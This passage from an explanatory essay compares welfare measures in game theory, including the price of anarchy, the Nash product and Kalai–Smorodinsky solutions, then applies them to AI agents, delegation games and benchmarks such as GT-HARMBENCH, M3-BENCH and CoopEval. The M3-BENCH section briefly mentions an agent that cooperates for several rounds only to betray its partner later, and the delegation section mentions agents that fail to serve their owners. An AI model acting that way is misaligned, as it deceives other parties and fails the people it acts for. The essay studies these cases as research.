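Now let s be an equilibrium and s′ the best outcome. Nobody gains by switching alone from an equilibrium, so W(s) is at least D(s, s′). Putting the two inequalities together and rearranging gives

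W(s′)/W(s) ≤ Λ^(1/λ)

In the prisoner's dilemma above, if one player switches from mutual defection to cooperation, that player gets 1, while mutual cooperation gives each player 3. With λ = 1, the condition therefore requires Λ to be at least 3, and 3 is enough for every other pair of outcomes. The theorem then guarantees that the price of anarchy is at most 3, which is twice its true value of 3/2.

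The method is more useful for a class of games too large to check one by one. Shilov and colleagues apply it to games in which each player chooses one resource, and a resource is worth less to its users the more crowded it is. If its value falls no faster than 1/xᵖ as the load x grows, the price of anarchy is at most 2ᵖ. Roughly, if a player moves to the resource she would use in the best arrangement, its current users may still be there, but on average they at most double the load she would have faced, so she keeps at least 1/2ᵖ of the value. When users share a channel's capacity equally, p is 1, so the weighted geometric mean of their surpluses at equilibrium is at least half of the best possible.

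The same limit holds for coarse correlated equilibria, which are patterns of joint play where no player would do better on average by committing in advance to one fixed action. Some simple learning methods lead to such patterns in the long run, so the limit also applies to players who are still adapting to each other.

Shilov and colleagues warn that we still can't fully understand the loss from decentralisation without comparing people's utilities. Suppose we measure welfare in a two-player game by the equally weighted geometric mean of the players' surpluses, and welfare at equilibrium is half the best possible. Both players may have lost half of their surplus, or one may have lost three quarters and the other nothing. The ratio of the best possible welfare to equilibrium welfare is 2 in both cases. To say whether they are equally bad, we need to know how the players' losses compare.

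### Two baselines, two verdicts

Suppose Ann and Ben can write a book together under plan X, which gives Ann a payoff of 8 and Ben 4, or plan Y, which gives Ann 5 and Ben 6. If they can't agree, they might write nothing and each get 0, or each write a shorter book alone, which gives Ann 1 and Ben 2. Either outcome is a reasonable account of what failing to cooperate means.

| Rule | Plan X | Plan Y | Choice |
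|---|---|---|---|
| Product, if they would otherwise write nothing | 8 × 4 = 32 | 5 × 6 = 30 | X |
| Product, if they would otherwise write alone | 7 × 2 = 14 | 4 × 4 = 16 | Y |
| Sum | 12 | 11 | X |
| Sum with Ann's payoffs halved | 8 | 8.5 | Y |

Halving Ann's payoffs doesn't change which outcome has the highest Nash product, and changing the baseline doesn't change which has the highest sum. Using the product instead of the sum therefore replaces dependence on the scale of each person's payoffs with dependence on the baseline. This seems an improvement, because a baseline is something that could happen and people can argue about whether it would, whereas no observation of Ann's choices could show whether her scale should run to 8 or to 80.

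Still, the facts don't always identify one baseline. Moulin considers where to put a public facility on a street when people want to live close to it. We could set a resident's zero at a distance equal to the whole street, or at the greatest distance the facility could be from her home. Suppose the street is a kilometre long, and one person lives at the start and another 600 metres along. Equalising their utilities puts the facility at 300 metres if we use the first zero and at 500 if we use the second. With either zero, the sum of their utilities is equally high anywhere between the two homes.

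Moulin adds that people always benefit from raising their own zero, the level from which their gains are measured. Suppose Ann and Ben divide a resource that each values in proportion to their share. Maximising the product of their gains gives them half each. If Ann persuades the planner that she would have had a fifth of the resource anyway, she gets 60 per cent.

The baseline must also be one that all players can beat at once. In matching pennies, no outcome improves on the equilibrium for both players, so we can't usefully measure the product from there. Outcomes below the baseline cause another problem, because two losses multiply to a positive number. If both players in the prisoner's dilemma could sabotage the interaction and get −100 each, each would lose 101 relative to mutual defection, and the product would be 10,201. We have to exclude such outcomes before we multiply. Even above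 the baseline, a player who barely gains has great influence on the product, since doubling her gain from 0.01 to 0.02 makes up for halving anyone else's.

### The product and lotteries

Ann and Ben could also choose their plan by lottery. If they would otherwise write nothing, the product of their expected gains is highest when the lottery picks plan X with probability two thirds. Ann then expects 7 and Ben about 4.67, so the product is about 32.7, higher than either plan gives with certainty. If they would otherwise write alone, the product is highest when that probability is one third.

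A planner who maximises expected utility can't strictly prefer a lottery to every one of its possible results, because an average can't exceed the largest number averaged. A planner who does have this preference may also be unwilling to accept the lottery's result. If it selects plan Y and she still uses writing nothing as her baseline, she would rather switch to plan X (32 against 30) or hold the lottery again.

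She could avoid this by calculating the product for each possible result and then averaging the products. But then, as in the earlier coin toss over who exploits whom, she would sometimes prefer one gamble to another when everyone is indifferent between them. Shilov and colleagues note that the two calculations differ, and multiply expected surpluses because players decide using expected payoffs. By Harsanyi's theorem, only a weighted sum avoids both problems.

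People who think fairness matters may see the preference for lotteries as a merit. Like Diamond's coin toss for an indivisible good, the lottery gives Ben a chance that plan X would deny him. The planner can then reasonably accept the result, because Ben has had his chance. This argument is more convincing in some cases than in others. Moulin finds shared time on the radio appealing, but when five boats are sinking and a rescuer can reach only one, he thinks nobody would hesitate to save the boat with the most people. The Nash product would instead give each boat a chance of rescue proportional to the number of people on board.

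### Equal shares of the best possible gain

Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, show that a different set of four axioms also leads to a unique solution for two people. They replace Nash's independence condition with monotonicity. Monotonicity requires that Ben not end up with less if new options mean he could get at least as much as before, whatever Ann gets, and Ann's best possible payoff hasn't changed.

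The Nash product can break this rule. Suppose Ann and Ben can get payoffs of (100, 0), (0, 100) or (75, 75), or any lottery over them, and the baseline is (0, 0). The product selects (75, 75), where it equals 5,625. If (100, 70) becomes available, the product selects that instead, because it equals 7,000 there. Ben's payoff falls from 75 to 70, even though the most he could get for any given payoff to Ann is at least as high as before.

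The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution finds the most each person could gain over the baseline, then gives both people the largest equal fraction of their own maximum. Here each could gain up to 100. They get 75 each before the new option is added, and afterwards a lottery gives each about 76.9. The units cancel because each person's gain is divided by that person's maximum gain.

The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution still needs a baseline. In an example from an online discussion of these rules, two dollars are lying on the ground. Ann can pick up one. Ben reaches the other first, but Ann can take it if he leaves it. Ann could therefore get at most $2 and Ben at most $1. With a baseline of zero, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives Ann $1.33 and Ben $0.67, while maximising the Nash product gives them $1 each. It seems odd that Ben should give up part of a dollar he could have picked up.

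A critic replied that the baseline was wrong and should be a dollar each, because each person can be sure of a dollar without the other's help. From there neither can gain unless the other loses, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution also leaves them with a dollar each. The person who gave the example accepted this. The reply is right about the two dollars, but the solution gives this result only because the baseline is already a dollar each.

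The critic suggested using what each player can guarantee alone as the baseline, and named equilibrium payoffs as the obvious alternative, though many games have several equilibria. Neither works well for cases such as a vote, where it is unclear what each person could do alone. The critic also proposed measuring from the expected result of letting a randomly chosen participant decide or, when people divide resources, from an equal division. These last two baselines are sensible because they treat people equally, so choosing either involves a judgement about fairness before any bargaining starts.

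Using a baseline can also favour the person who can make the worse threat. Suppose Ann and Ben are dividing a dollar, and Ann can destroy $20 of Ben's money at no cost to herself if they disagree. The baseline is then 0 for her and −20 for him. The Nash product gives her the whole dollar, because avoiding the loss already counts as a gain of $20 for Ben. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives her about 95 cents. Nash avoided this problem in 1950 by considering only cases where neither person can affect the other without consent. Someone who uses either rule to judge welfare needs a similar restriction, or the person who can do more damage will appear to deserve more.

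The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution also compares payoffs between people. In effect, it rescales each person's payoffs so that the baseline is 0 and the best possible gain is 1, then makes the results equal instead of adding them. Like relative utilitarianism, it therefore assumes that people have equal stakes.

### Measuring mutual advantage

*Team Reasoning and a Measure of Mutual Advantage in Games* (Karpus and Radzvilas, 2016) proposes a similar measure for a different purpose. In team reasoning, each player asks what "we" should do, then does her part in the best joint plan. Earlier writers often used the sum of payoffs to illustrate the team's aim. Maximising that sum can require one member to sacrifice everything for another, and the result depends on the players' units. Karpus and Radzvilas wanted an aim that avoids both problems.

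They give each player a reference payoff and measure her individual advantage from an outcome as

(her payoff − her reference payoff)/(her best payoff − her reference payoff)

The mutual advantage of an outcome is the lowest of these fractions. If one player gets 30 per cent of the way to her best payoff and the other gets 20 per cent, their mutual advantage is 20 per cent. The team chooses the outcome with the highest mutual advantage among those that give every player at least what she could guarantee alone.

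In one of their examples, two players can get 4 each, either player can get 10 while the other gets 1, or both can get 0. The unequal outcomes have the highest sum, 11. With reference payoffs of 0, however, their mutual advantage is only 10 per cent, compared with 40 per cent for the equal outcome, so a team chooses 4 each.

For two players who can use any lottery over outcomes, the outcome with the highest mutual advantage is the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, if both methods use the same reference and best payoffs. So the reference points matter as much here. Karpus and Radzvilas consider three: a player's worst payoff in the game, her worst payoff among outcomes that self-interested reasoning could lead to, and the payoff she can guarantee alone. They use this game to show how much depends on the choice.

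| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 10, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Down** | 9, 0 | 9, 10 |

Self-interested reasoning doesn't rule out any of these outcomes, so on either measure that uses worst payoffs, both reference points are 0. Down and Right then gives the row player 90 per cent of her best payoff and the column player 100 per cent, for a mutual advantage of 90 per cent. Up and Left gives only 10 per cent, so the team chooses Down and Right.

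But the row player can guarantee herself 9 by choosing Down. If we measure from guaranteed payoffs, she gains nothing from Down and Right, so that outcome's mutual advantage falls to 0. Up and Left still has a mutual advantage of 10 per cent, so the team chooses it instead. The row player's payoff rises from 9 to 10 and the column player's falls from 10 to 1. This is strange even if we don't compare their units, because he drops from the top of his scale almost to the bottom so that she can move up the last tenth of hers.

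Karpus and Radzvilas acknowledge that they equate a unit of one player's advantage with a unit of another's, and note that this is close to Hausman's zero-one rule. The economist Ken Binmore objects to that rule with the example of a jaded Eve, who finds the best option only slightly less dull than the worst, and an eager Adam, for whom the difference is enormous. He asks why we should treat the two differences as equal.

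Karpus and Radzvilas reply that the objection assumes we can already compare Eve's wellbeing with Adam's, whereas their measure is for cases where we can't. Where we can, they would first rescale each player's advantage to reflect the comparison. This is a good reply if Adam and Eve only need a way to settle on a joint plan, because both can calculate the fractions from the game and their agreed reference points. It doesn't justify an outsider's use of the measure to say which outcome is better for them. By taking the lower of the two fractions, the outsider treats a tenth of the way up Eve's scale as equal to a tenth of the way up Adam's, but not knowing how much each has at stake is no reason to think the stakes are equal.

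## How do these problems appear in research on AI agents?

Adam and Eve can agree on a joint plan themselves, but when software chooses for people, its designers must decide how much one person's gains count against another's. They may do this without noticing, by choosing the scale on which each program records its owner's preferences.

Sourbut and colleagues study this problem in what they call delegation games, where each person has one software agent and only the agents act. Every outcome therefore has two sets of payoffs, one for the agents and one for the people they act for. Two personal assistants arranging a meeting for their owners would be playing such a game.

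The agents' owners can do badly because of a failure of control, where an agent doesn't serve its own owner, or a failure of cooperation, where the agents don't work well together. Either failure can come from preferences or from ability. An agent may have different preferences from its owner, or it may share them and be bad at satisfying them. To measure a failure of ability, Sourbut and colleagues hold the other agents' strategies fixed and find where the agent's payoff falls between the lowest and highest it could have got. Like Kosoy's measure, this needs no common unit.

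### The calibration ratio

Faithful agents have exactly their owners' preferences. When they maximise their own total utility, the outcome is guaranteed only to be Pareto-optimal for the people. If another outcome were better for one person and worse for nobody, it would also be better for one agent and worse for none. The agents' total would then be higher, so they would have chosen that outcome instead.

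To say when the people's own total is also as high as possible, we have to compare the size of each person's utilities with the size of her agent's. Sourbut and colleagues first subtract a central value from a utility function and then measure how far the remaining numbers are from zero. Person i's calibration ratio is

rᵢ = (size of person i's utilities)/(size of her agent's utilities)

If the agent is faithful, her utility equals rᵢ times her agent's utility, plus a constant. The people's total is therefore

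r₁u₁ + r₂u₂ + … + rₙuₙ + a constant

where uᵢ is the utility of agent i. When all the ratios are equal, this is just the agents' total in a different unit, so both totals are highest at the same outcome. When the ratios differ, the agents add up their utilities with the wrong weights. In the earlier example where one machine multiplied the row player's payoffs by ten, the ratios are 1/10 and 1.

Equal ratios are meaningful only if the people's utilities are measured in comparable units. If we multiply the numbers for one person's utilities by ten, her ratio rises tenfold, although neither she nor her agent has changed. Designers can therefore use the condition to carry a comparison between people over to their agents, but they must get the comparison from somewhere else. Sourbut and colleagues measure the people's welfare by their average utility, and call this a good starting place even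 if we don't know the right way to combine people's utilities.

### Two cars and their passengers

The two self-driving cars from the earlier example have passengers, whose preferences differ from the cars'.

| First car, second car | Cars' payoffs | Cars' sum | Passengers' payoffs | Passengers' sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autobahn, autobahn | 3, 3 | 6 | 2, 3 | 5 |
| Autobahn, beachfront | 6, 2 | 8 | 3, 3 | 6 |
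| Beachfront, autobahn | 2, 6 | 8 | 4, 6 | 10 |
| Beachfront, beachfront | 0, 0 | 0 | 3, 0 | 3 |

Two selfish cars both take the autobahn, which gives the passengers a sum of 5. Two cooperative cars take different roads, which gives the cars a sum of 8. They can do this in two ways, one giving the passengers a sum of 6 and the other a sum of 10. The cars' sum is 8 either way, so it gives no reason to prefer the one that is better for the passengers.

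The cars' sum is even less informative when each car chooses its road at random. If the probabilities give the cars an expected sum of 7, the passengers' expected sum can be as low as 5.5 or as high as 9.125.

In this example, Sourbut and colleagues measure size by the largest distance from the midpoint of the range. Each car's payoffs range from 0 to 6, so their size is 3. The first passenger's payoffs range from 2 to 4, so their size is 1, and the second passenger's range from 0 to 6, so their size is 3. The ratios are therefore 1/3 for the first pair and 1 for the second.

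The paper's appendix prints these two ratios the other way round, although the sizes it lists agree with the ones here. Its formula for the central value also seems to contain a slip. The formula gives half the difference between the highest and lowest payoffs, which would be 1 for the first passenger, but the calculation that follows subtracts 3, which is half their sum. Neither slip affects the paper's theorems. The ratios don't depend much on how we measure size here. They are 0.33 and 0.98 with the method used in the paper's experiments, which takes distances from the average payoff and combines them by squaring.

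The unequal ratios can't be the whole cause of the gap between 6 and 10, because the outcome worth 10 is the favourite of both passengers. If each car shared its passenger's preferences, that outcome would give both cars their highest payoff, and they would choose it whatever the ratios were. The problem starts with the first car, which gets its highest payoff from having the autobahn to itself, although its passenger would rather be on the beachfront road. On the paper's scale, where 0 means opposite preferences and 1 means identical ones, the first car's alignment with its passenger is 1/3, compared with 5/6 for the second.

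Still, correcting the ratios would also solve the problem in this case. If we divide the first car's payoffs by 3, the cars' sums become 4 when the first car has the autobahn to itself and 6.67 when the second does, so they choose the outcome worth 10. This works partly by luck, since better weights don't generally make up for an agent that has the wrong goal.

We can isolate the effect of unequal ratios by making both cars faithful. Let the second passenger's payoffs equal her car's, and let the first passenger's be a third of his car's, plus 2. The ratios are still 1/3 and 1.

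| First car, second car | Cars' sum | Passengers' payoffs | Passengers' sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autobahn, autobahn | 6 | 3, 3 | 6 |
| Autobahn, beachfront | 8 | 4, 2 | 6 |
| Beachfront, autobahn | 8 | 2.67, 6 | 8.67 |
| Beachfront, beachfront | 0 | 2, 0 | 2 |

The passengers now want different things, and the two best outcomes for the cars are both Pareto optimal for the passengers. But the passengers' summed utility differs by 2.67 between these outcomes. If the first car valued an empty autobahn at 6.3 instead of 6, the cars would no longer be indifferent and would choose the outcome that gives the passengers a sum of 6.1, even though each car is perfectly faithful and the two cooperate perfectly.

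### How much do unequal ratios cost?

Sourbut and colleagues prove an upper limit on how far the people's average utility can fall below its maximum. The limit adds up the effects of unfaithful agents, individual mistakes and failures to cooperate, plus a remainder for unequal ratios. The remainder disappears when the ratios are equal. It also disappears when all the agents have identical preferences, because no agent then gains at another's expense.

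They test these results on randomly generated games. In the main experiment, each game has about ten outcomes. They vary one of the four measures at a time, holding the other three at 0.9, and generate 25 games at each step. The people's average welfare rises with each measure, though faithfulness matters more than capability in games this small. They draw the sizes of the people's and the agents' utilities from the range 0.5 to 1.5, so the ratio of any two sizes can be anywhere from 1/3 to 3.

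A further set of simulations isolates the effect of the ratios. It plots 10⁵ games, including some with four people whose ratios are all 1, some where one person's ratio is 1.4, and some where it is 2. When the ratios are unequal, the people can fall short of their highest total even if every agent is faithful and the agents reach the highest total on their own payoffs. This happens when a trade between two agents raises the agents' sum but lowers their owners' sum.

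The plots show that the loss occurs, but the paper doesn't report its average size. The earlier calculation for a planner who chooses from a large pool of outcomes gives a rough estimate. Suppose the four people's utilities vary independently, following the same bell curve, and all the agents are faithful. If one ratio is 1.4 and the rest are 1, the agents' favourite outcome gives the people about 99 per cent of the greatest possible gain over an average outcome. If that ratio is 2 instead, it gives them about 97 per cent.

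The loss can be much larger in individual games. When we measure each person's utility from her worst outcome, the earlier limit allows a loss of up to 29 per cent at a ratio of 1.4 and up to 50 per cent at a ratio of 2. A designer who tested agents only on random games might therefore think calibration unimportant, so the tests should also include games in which one person's large gain competes with another's.

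### Does "agent welfare" mean anything?

All of this relies on adding up the agents' utilities, which seems even harder to justify than adding up people's. Sourbut and colleagues accept in an appendix that welfare may not exist in an artificial system, or that we may be unable to discover it. The agents' utilities represent the preferences shown in their behaviour, and different agents' utilities need not share a unit.

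They keep the sum anyway, as a description of how the agents cooperate. Agents that cooperate fully make every change that benefits one of them without harming another, so they reach a Pareto-optimal outcome. The economist Menahem Yaari, whose work the appendix cites, showed in 1981 that every such outcome maximises some weighted sum of utilities, given suitable assumptions about the options. We can therefore describe the agents as maximising a weighted total without claiming that the total is good for them. The weights might come from their owners' instructions or from the exchange rate between resources, and they need not be fair.

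This seems a sound way to fix the mathematics, although behaviour may not reveal the weights precisely. In the prisoner's dilemma, two agents that both cooperate maximise ku₁ + u₂ for every k between 2/3 and 1.5. Someone who saw only that choice could not tell whether the agents counted the two owners equally or gave one a third more weight. Narrowing the range would require observing other choices, with harder trade-offs.

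A rise in the agents' total utility is valuable in itself only if the agents' wellbeing matters morally, as it would if they were human. Otherwise, the total matters only as evidence about their owners.

### A benchmark that counts the highest sum as success

Tests of language models usually have one payoff table instead of two, and use it to judge how well a group of models did. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models, released in 2024 and 2025, on 1,535 stories about high-stakes decisions. The stories follow six standard two-player games, including the prisoner's dilemma. In one story, the defence ministers of two rival states each decide whether to limit autonomous weapons or speed up their development.

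The model reads each side's story separately and recommends an action. Cobben and colleagues count the result as correct if the two actions lead to an outcome with the highest summed payoff. The models got 61 per cent right on average, ranging from 33 per cent for Qwen3 30B to 87 per cent for Claude 4.5 Opus.

Unlike the worst-to-best score, this measure doesn't depend on the lowest sum, so nobody could raise it by adding a disastrous option that no model would choose. But it treats every outcome below the best total as a complete failure, whether the group narrowly misses that total or ends in catastrophe. In the running prisoner's dilemma, a lone defection would count the same as mutual defection, even though a lone defection has a worst-to-best score of 0.75.

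Cobben and colleagues also considered ranking outcomes by the lower of the two payoffs, and by the Nash product with each player's lowest payoff as the baseline. The sum and these two alternatives select the same best outcomes in 90 per cent of the scenarios. The exceptions are all versions of Chicken, named after a contest in which two drivers speed towards each other. Each driver most wants to go straight while the other swerves, but they crash if neither swerves. The sum is often the same whether one or both players give way, but the lower payoff is highest only when both do. Since the three measures mostly agree, the main results use only the sum.

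### Would the agreement survive rescaling one player?

GPT-5.1, the language model that wrote the stories, also chose the payoffs for each one, using whole numbers between −10 and 10 that fit the pattern of the intended game. Cobben and colleagues acknowledge that summing these payoffs assumes the players' utilities are comparable, and they defend the assumption by pointing to symmetry. The two players' payoffs are exact mirror images in 85 per cent of the scenarios, and in the rest the players' rankings of the outcomes still mirror each other. They conclude that weighting the players equally is principled rather than arbitrary.

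This defence is weak. GPT-5.1 gave both ministers' payoffs the same pattern because the benchmark contains only symmetric games. This doesn't show that either state would lose as much as the other if it fell behind in an arms race.

They also check whether the results depend on the exact payoffs. For each scenario, they replace the payoffs 1,000 times with others in the same order and find the best outcome again. The best outcome changes in 67 per cent of the draws for Chicken and never in the other five games. The ranking of the models hardly changes. But each replacement applies to both players alike, so the test can't show what would happen if one player's unit were wrong. In the prisoner's dilemma, they also use only replacements that keep the sum for mutual cooperation above the sum for a lone defection, so the best outcome there couldn't have changed.

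We can work out the effect of rescaling one player from the margins that Cobben and colleagues report. In the prisoner's dilemma, the margin g is the difference between the sums for mutual cooperation and for a lone defection, divided by the distance between the highest and lowest payoffs. In the running game it is (6 − 5)/5, or 0.2. When the players' payoffs mirror each other, mutual cooperation keeps the highest sum until we multiply the row player's payoffs by more than

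(1 + g)/(1 − g)

For the running game this gives a multiplier of 1.5, as we found at the start. The benchmark's prisoner's dilemmas have an average margin of 0.56 and a minimum of 0.14. The best outcome would change at a multiplier of about 3.5 in a scenario with the average margin, and at about 1.3 in the one with the smallest. Since all the payoffs are whole numbers between −10 and 10, a multiplier of 20 would be enough to change the best outcome in all 490 prisoner's dilemmas. The Nash product would still be highest at mutual cooperation in all of them, so the measures would no longer agree.

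The agreement would also fail in Battle of the Sexes, where two players want to make the same choice but have different favourites. Suppose their payoffs are (5, 3) if they settle on the row player's favourite, (3, 5) if they settle on the column player's, and 0 each if they don't match. The two favourites then tie on the sum, the minimum payoff and the Nash product. If we multiply the row player's payoffs by ten, the row player's favourite has the higher sum, the column player's favourite has the higher minimum payoff, and the Nash products are still equal.

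| Measure | Row player's favourite (50, 3) | Column player's favourite (30, 5) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 53 | 35 | Row player's |
| Lower payoff | 3 | 5 | Column player's |
| Nash product | 150 | 150 | Tie |

Agreement is certain to hold under any rescaling in only three of the six games, those where the players' interests don't conflict over the best outcomes. These make up 525 of the 1,535 scenarios, or about a third. The 90 per cent figure therefore shows that the choice of formula matters little if we accept the payoffs as comparable, but it gives no evidence that they are comparable.

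Some of the findings don't need that assumption. In the benchmark's prisoner's dilemmas, an answer counts as correct if both sides cooperated, which they did 47 per cent of the time. Both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection however their utilities are scaled, so we can call mutual defection the worse outcome without adding their utilities together.

### Whose interests do the payoffs represent?

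The payoffs in this benchmark are meant to represent what the people in the stories stand to gain or lose, but they cover only the two who make the decisions. In one story, two psychiatrists running trials of the same drug each choose whether to explain its risks fully or to hurry patients into consenting. The patients have the most to lose, but only the psychiatrists have payoffs. The highest sum for the psychiatrists also protects the patients in this case, because both psychiatrists do better if neither cuts corners. In other prisoner's dilemmas, cooperation can harm outsiders, as when two firms agree to keep prices high at their customers' expense. Calling the highest sum "socially optimal" therefore requires checking whether it leaves out anyone the decisions affect.

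The models are also like the agents in a delegation game, because each recommends an action to one party. A model that tells a minister to speed up weapons development lowers the benchmark's score, but it may be serving the minister faithfully. The score combines a model's loyalty to its client with its concern for the other side, so a low score could come from too much loyalty or too little concern.

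The models' choices depend heavily on how the payoffs are presented. In the main test, the models were given only the stories. When Cobben and colleagues added the numbers to the prisoner's dilemma and Chicken stories, the share of outcomes with the highest sum fell by 10.6 percentage points across 14 models. When they removed the stories and left only the numbers, the models reached the equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma, mutual defection, about 91 per cent of the time. One reading is that the numbers make the models more selfish. Another is that the models treat a payoff given without a story as including everything the player cares about, as standard game theory does, in which case defecting is the correct answer. The right remedy depends on which reading is correct, and we can't determine that from the sum.

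The benchmark's most successful remedy was to tell each side that a trusted mediator recommended a certain action. In a test of six models, this raised the share of best outcomes by 31 points. The mediator recommended the action that leads to the highest Nash product, which is also the outcome the benchmark counts as correct, except in Chicken. The gain may therefore show that models follow advice from a trusted source, and not that they have become better at finding outcomes that are good for both sides.

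### Points set by the rules of a game

Other benchmarks use points defined by the rules of the game. *M3-BENCH* (Xie, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 language models and 50 people on 24 games that mix shared and conflicting interests, from two-player games with a single choice to group games with hidden roles. People and models played under the same payoff rules, so their points share a common unit, but they don't measure welfare.

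Dividing a group's total by the highest possible total also requires a meaningful zero, which points may not have. Suppose four players start with 10 points each, and the game doubles whatever they put into a shared pot and divides it equally among them. If they all contribute everything, they finish with 80 points. If nobody contributes, they finish with 40, which is half the highest possible total. But if we count only the points gained during the game, the group that contributes nothing gets 0 out of 40. The worst-to-best score for that group is 0 whether or not we count the starting points.

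Xie and colleagues object to measures based on results for a different reason. An agent may cooperate for several rounds only in order to betray its partner later, and its early payoffs look the same as a sincere cooperator's. They therefore score behaviour, reasoning and communication separately. In the hardest games, a reasoning version of DeepSeek-V3.2 averaged 94 out of 100 for reasoning but only 58 for communication. The language model that judged the reasoning was also one of the 11 models tested, so we should treat small differences with caution. This objection is sound if we want to predict what an agent will do next. But it doesn't count against using payoffs to measure how well the group has done so far, since a person who receives 10 points has them whatever her partner was planning.

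*CoopEval*, the benchmark whose rescaled scores we discussed earlier, also uses abstract points, as Cobben and colleagues note when they contrast it with their own stories. It rates each model by its own payoff against a population of other models. A model's rating can rise while the group does worse. Suppose nine players in a population always cooperate and one always defects, and each pair plays the running prisoner's dilemma. On a scale where universal defection is worth 0 and universal cooperation 1, being exploited is worth −0.5 and exploiting someone 2.

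The defector exploits everyone, so its rating is 2. Each cooperator averages 0.83. The population's average is 0.95, slightly lower than if all ten had cooperated. Someone choosing a model to act for her in this population would want the defector, and the rating is the right measure for that choice because she needs to compare only her own payoffs under different models. A regulator deciding which models to allow also has to decide how to weigh one person's gains against another's.

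### When agents use different measures of welfare

In *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (2021), Julian Stastny, Jesse Clifton and colleagues studied agents that use different payoffs or different rules for combining them. They pointed out that most research on cooperation used games with one cooperative outcome that everyone could accept, whereas many real situations have several, and the parties disagree about which is fair. They found that learning agents that cooperate well when there is one such outcome can fail when there are several, because each holds out for the outcome that scores highest on its own measure of welfare.

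This can happen with Ann and Ben's book. Plan X would give Ann 8 and Ben 4, and plan Y would give Ann 5 and Ben 6. An agent that maximises the sum prefers X, because its total is 12 and Y's is 11. An agent that maximises the lower payoff prefers Y, because its lower payoff is 5 and X's is 4. Both agents take both people's payoffs into account and use the same numbers, but the book doesn't get written if neither agent accepts the other's plan.

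The same researchers built agents that could accept more than one standard of fairness, and these cooperated considerably more often. However, an agent that accepts many standards gives others a reason to insist on the one that suits them best. The researchers concluded that no such design could remove this risk completely without giving up some cooperation. Rescaling payoffs first wouldn't remove this risk either, since the agents would still have to agree on how to rescale.

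More recent tests pair language models that were not trained on an explicit measure of welfare. Cobben and colleagues combined the recorded choices of different models and found that mixed pairs reached the highest sum in 57 per cent of scenarios, compared with 63 per cent when each model played against itself. The rate fell most for the most cooperative models. For Claude 4.5 Opus it fell from 88 to 67 per cent, mainly because its partners defected in the prisoner's dilemma.

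In Battle of the Sexes, pairs of different models did about 6 points better than models playing themselves. When a model plays itself, both sides often insist on their own favourite and both lose, which is less likely with two different models. This doesn't directly test the 2021 finding, because the models may have differed in how selfishly they played and not in what they treated as fair. But it shows that two players who reason the same way can still fail to agree, if that reasoning leads each to insist on its own favourite.
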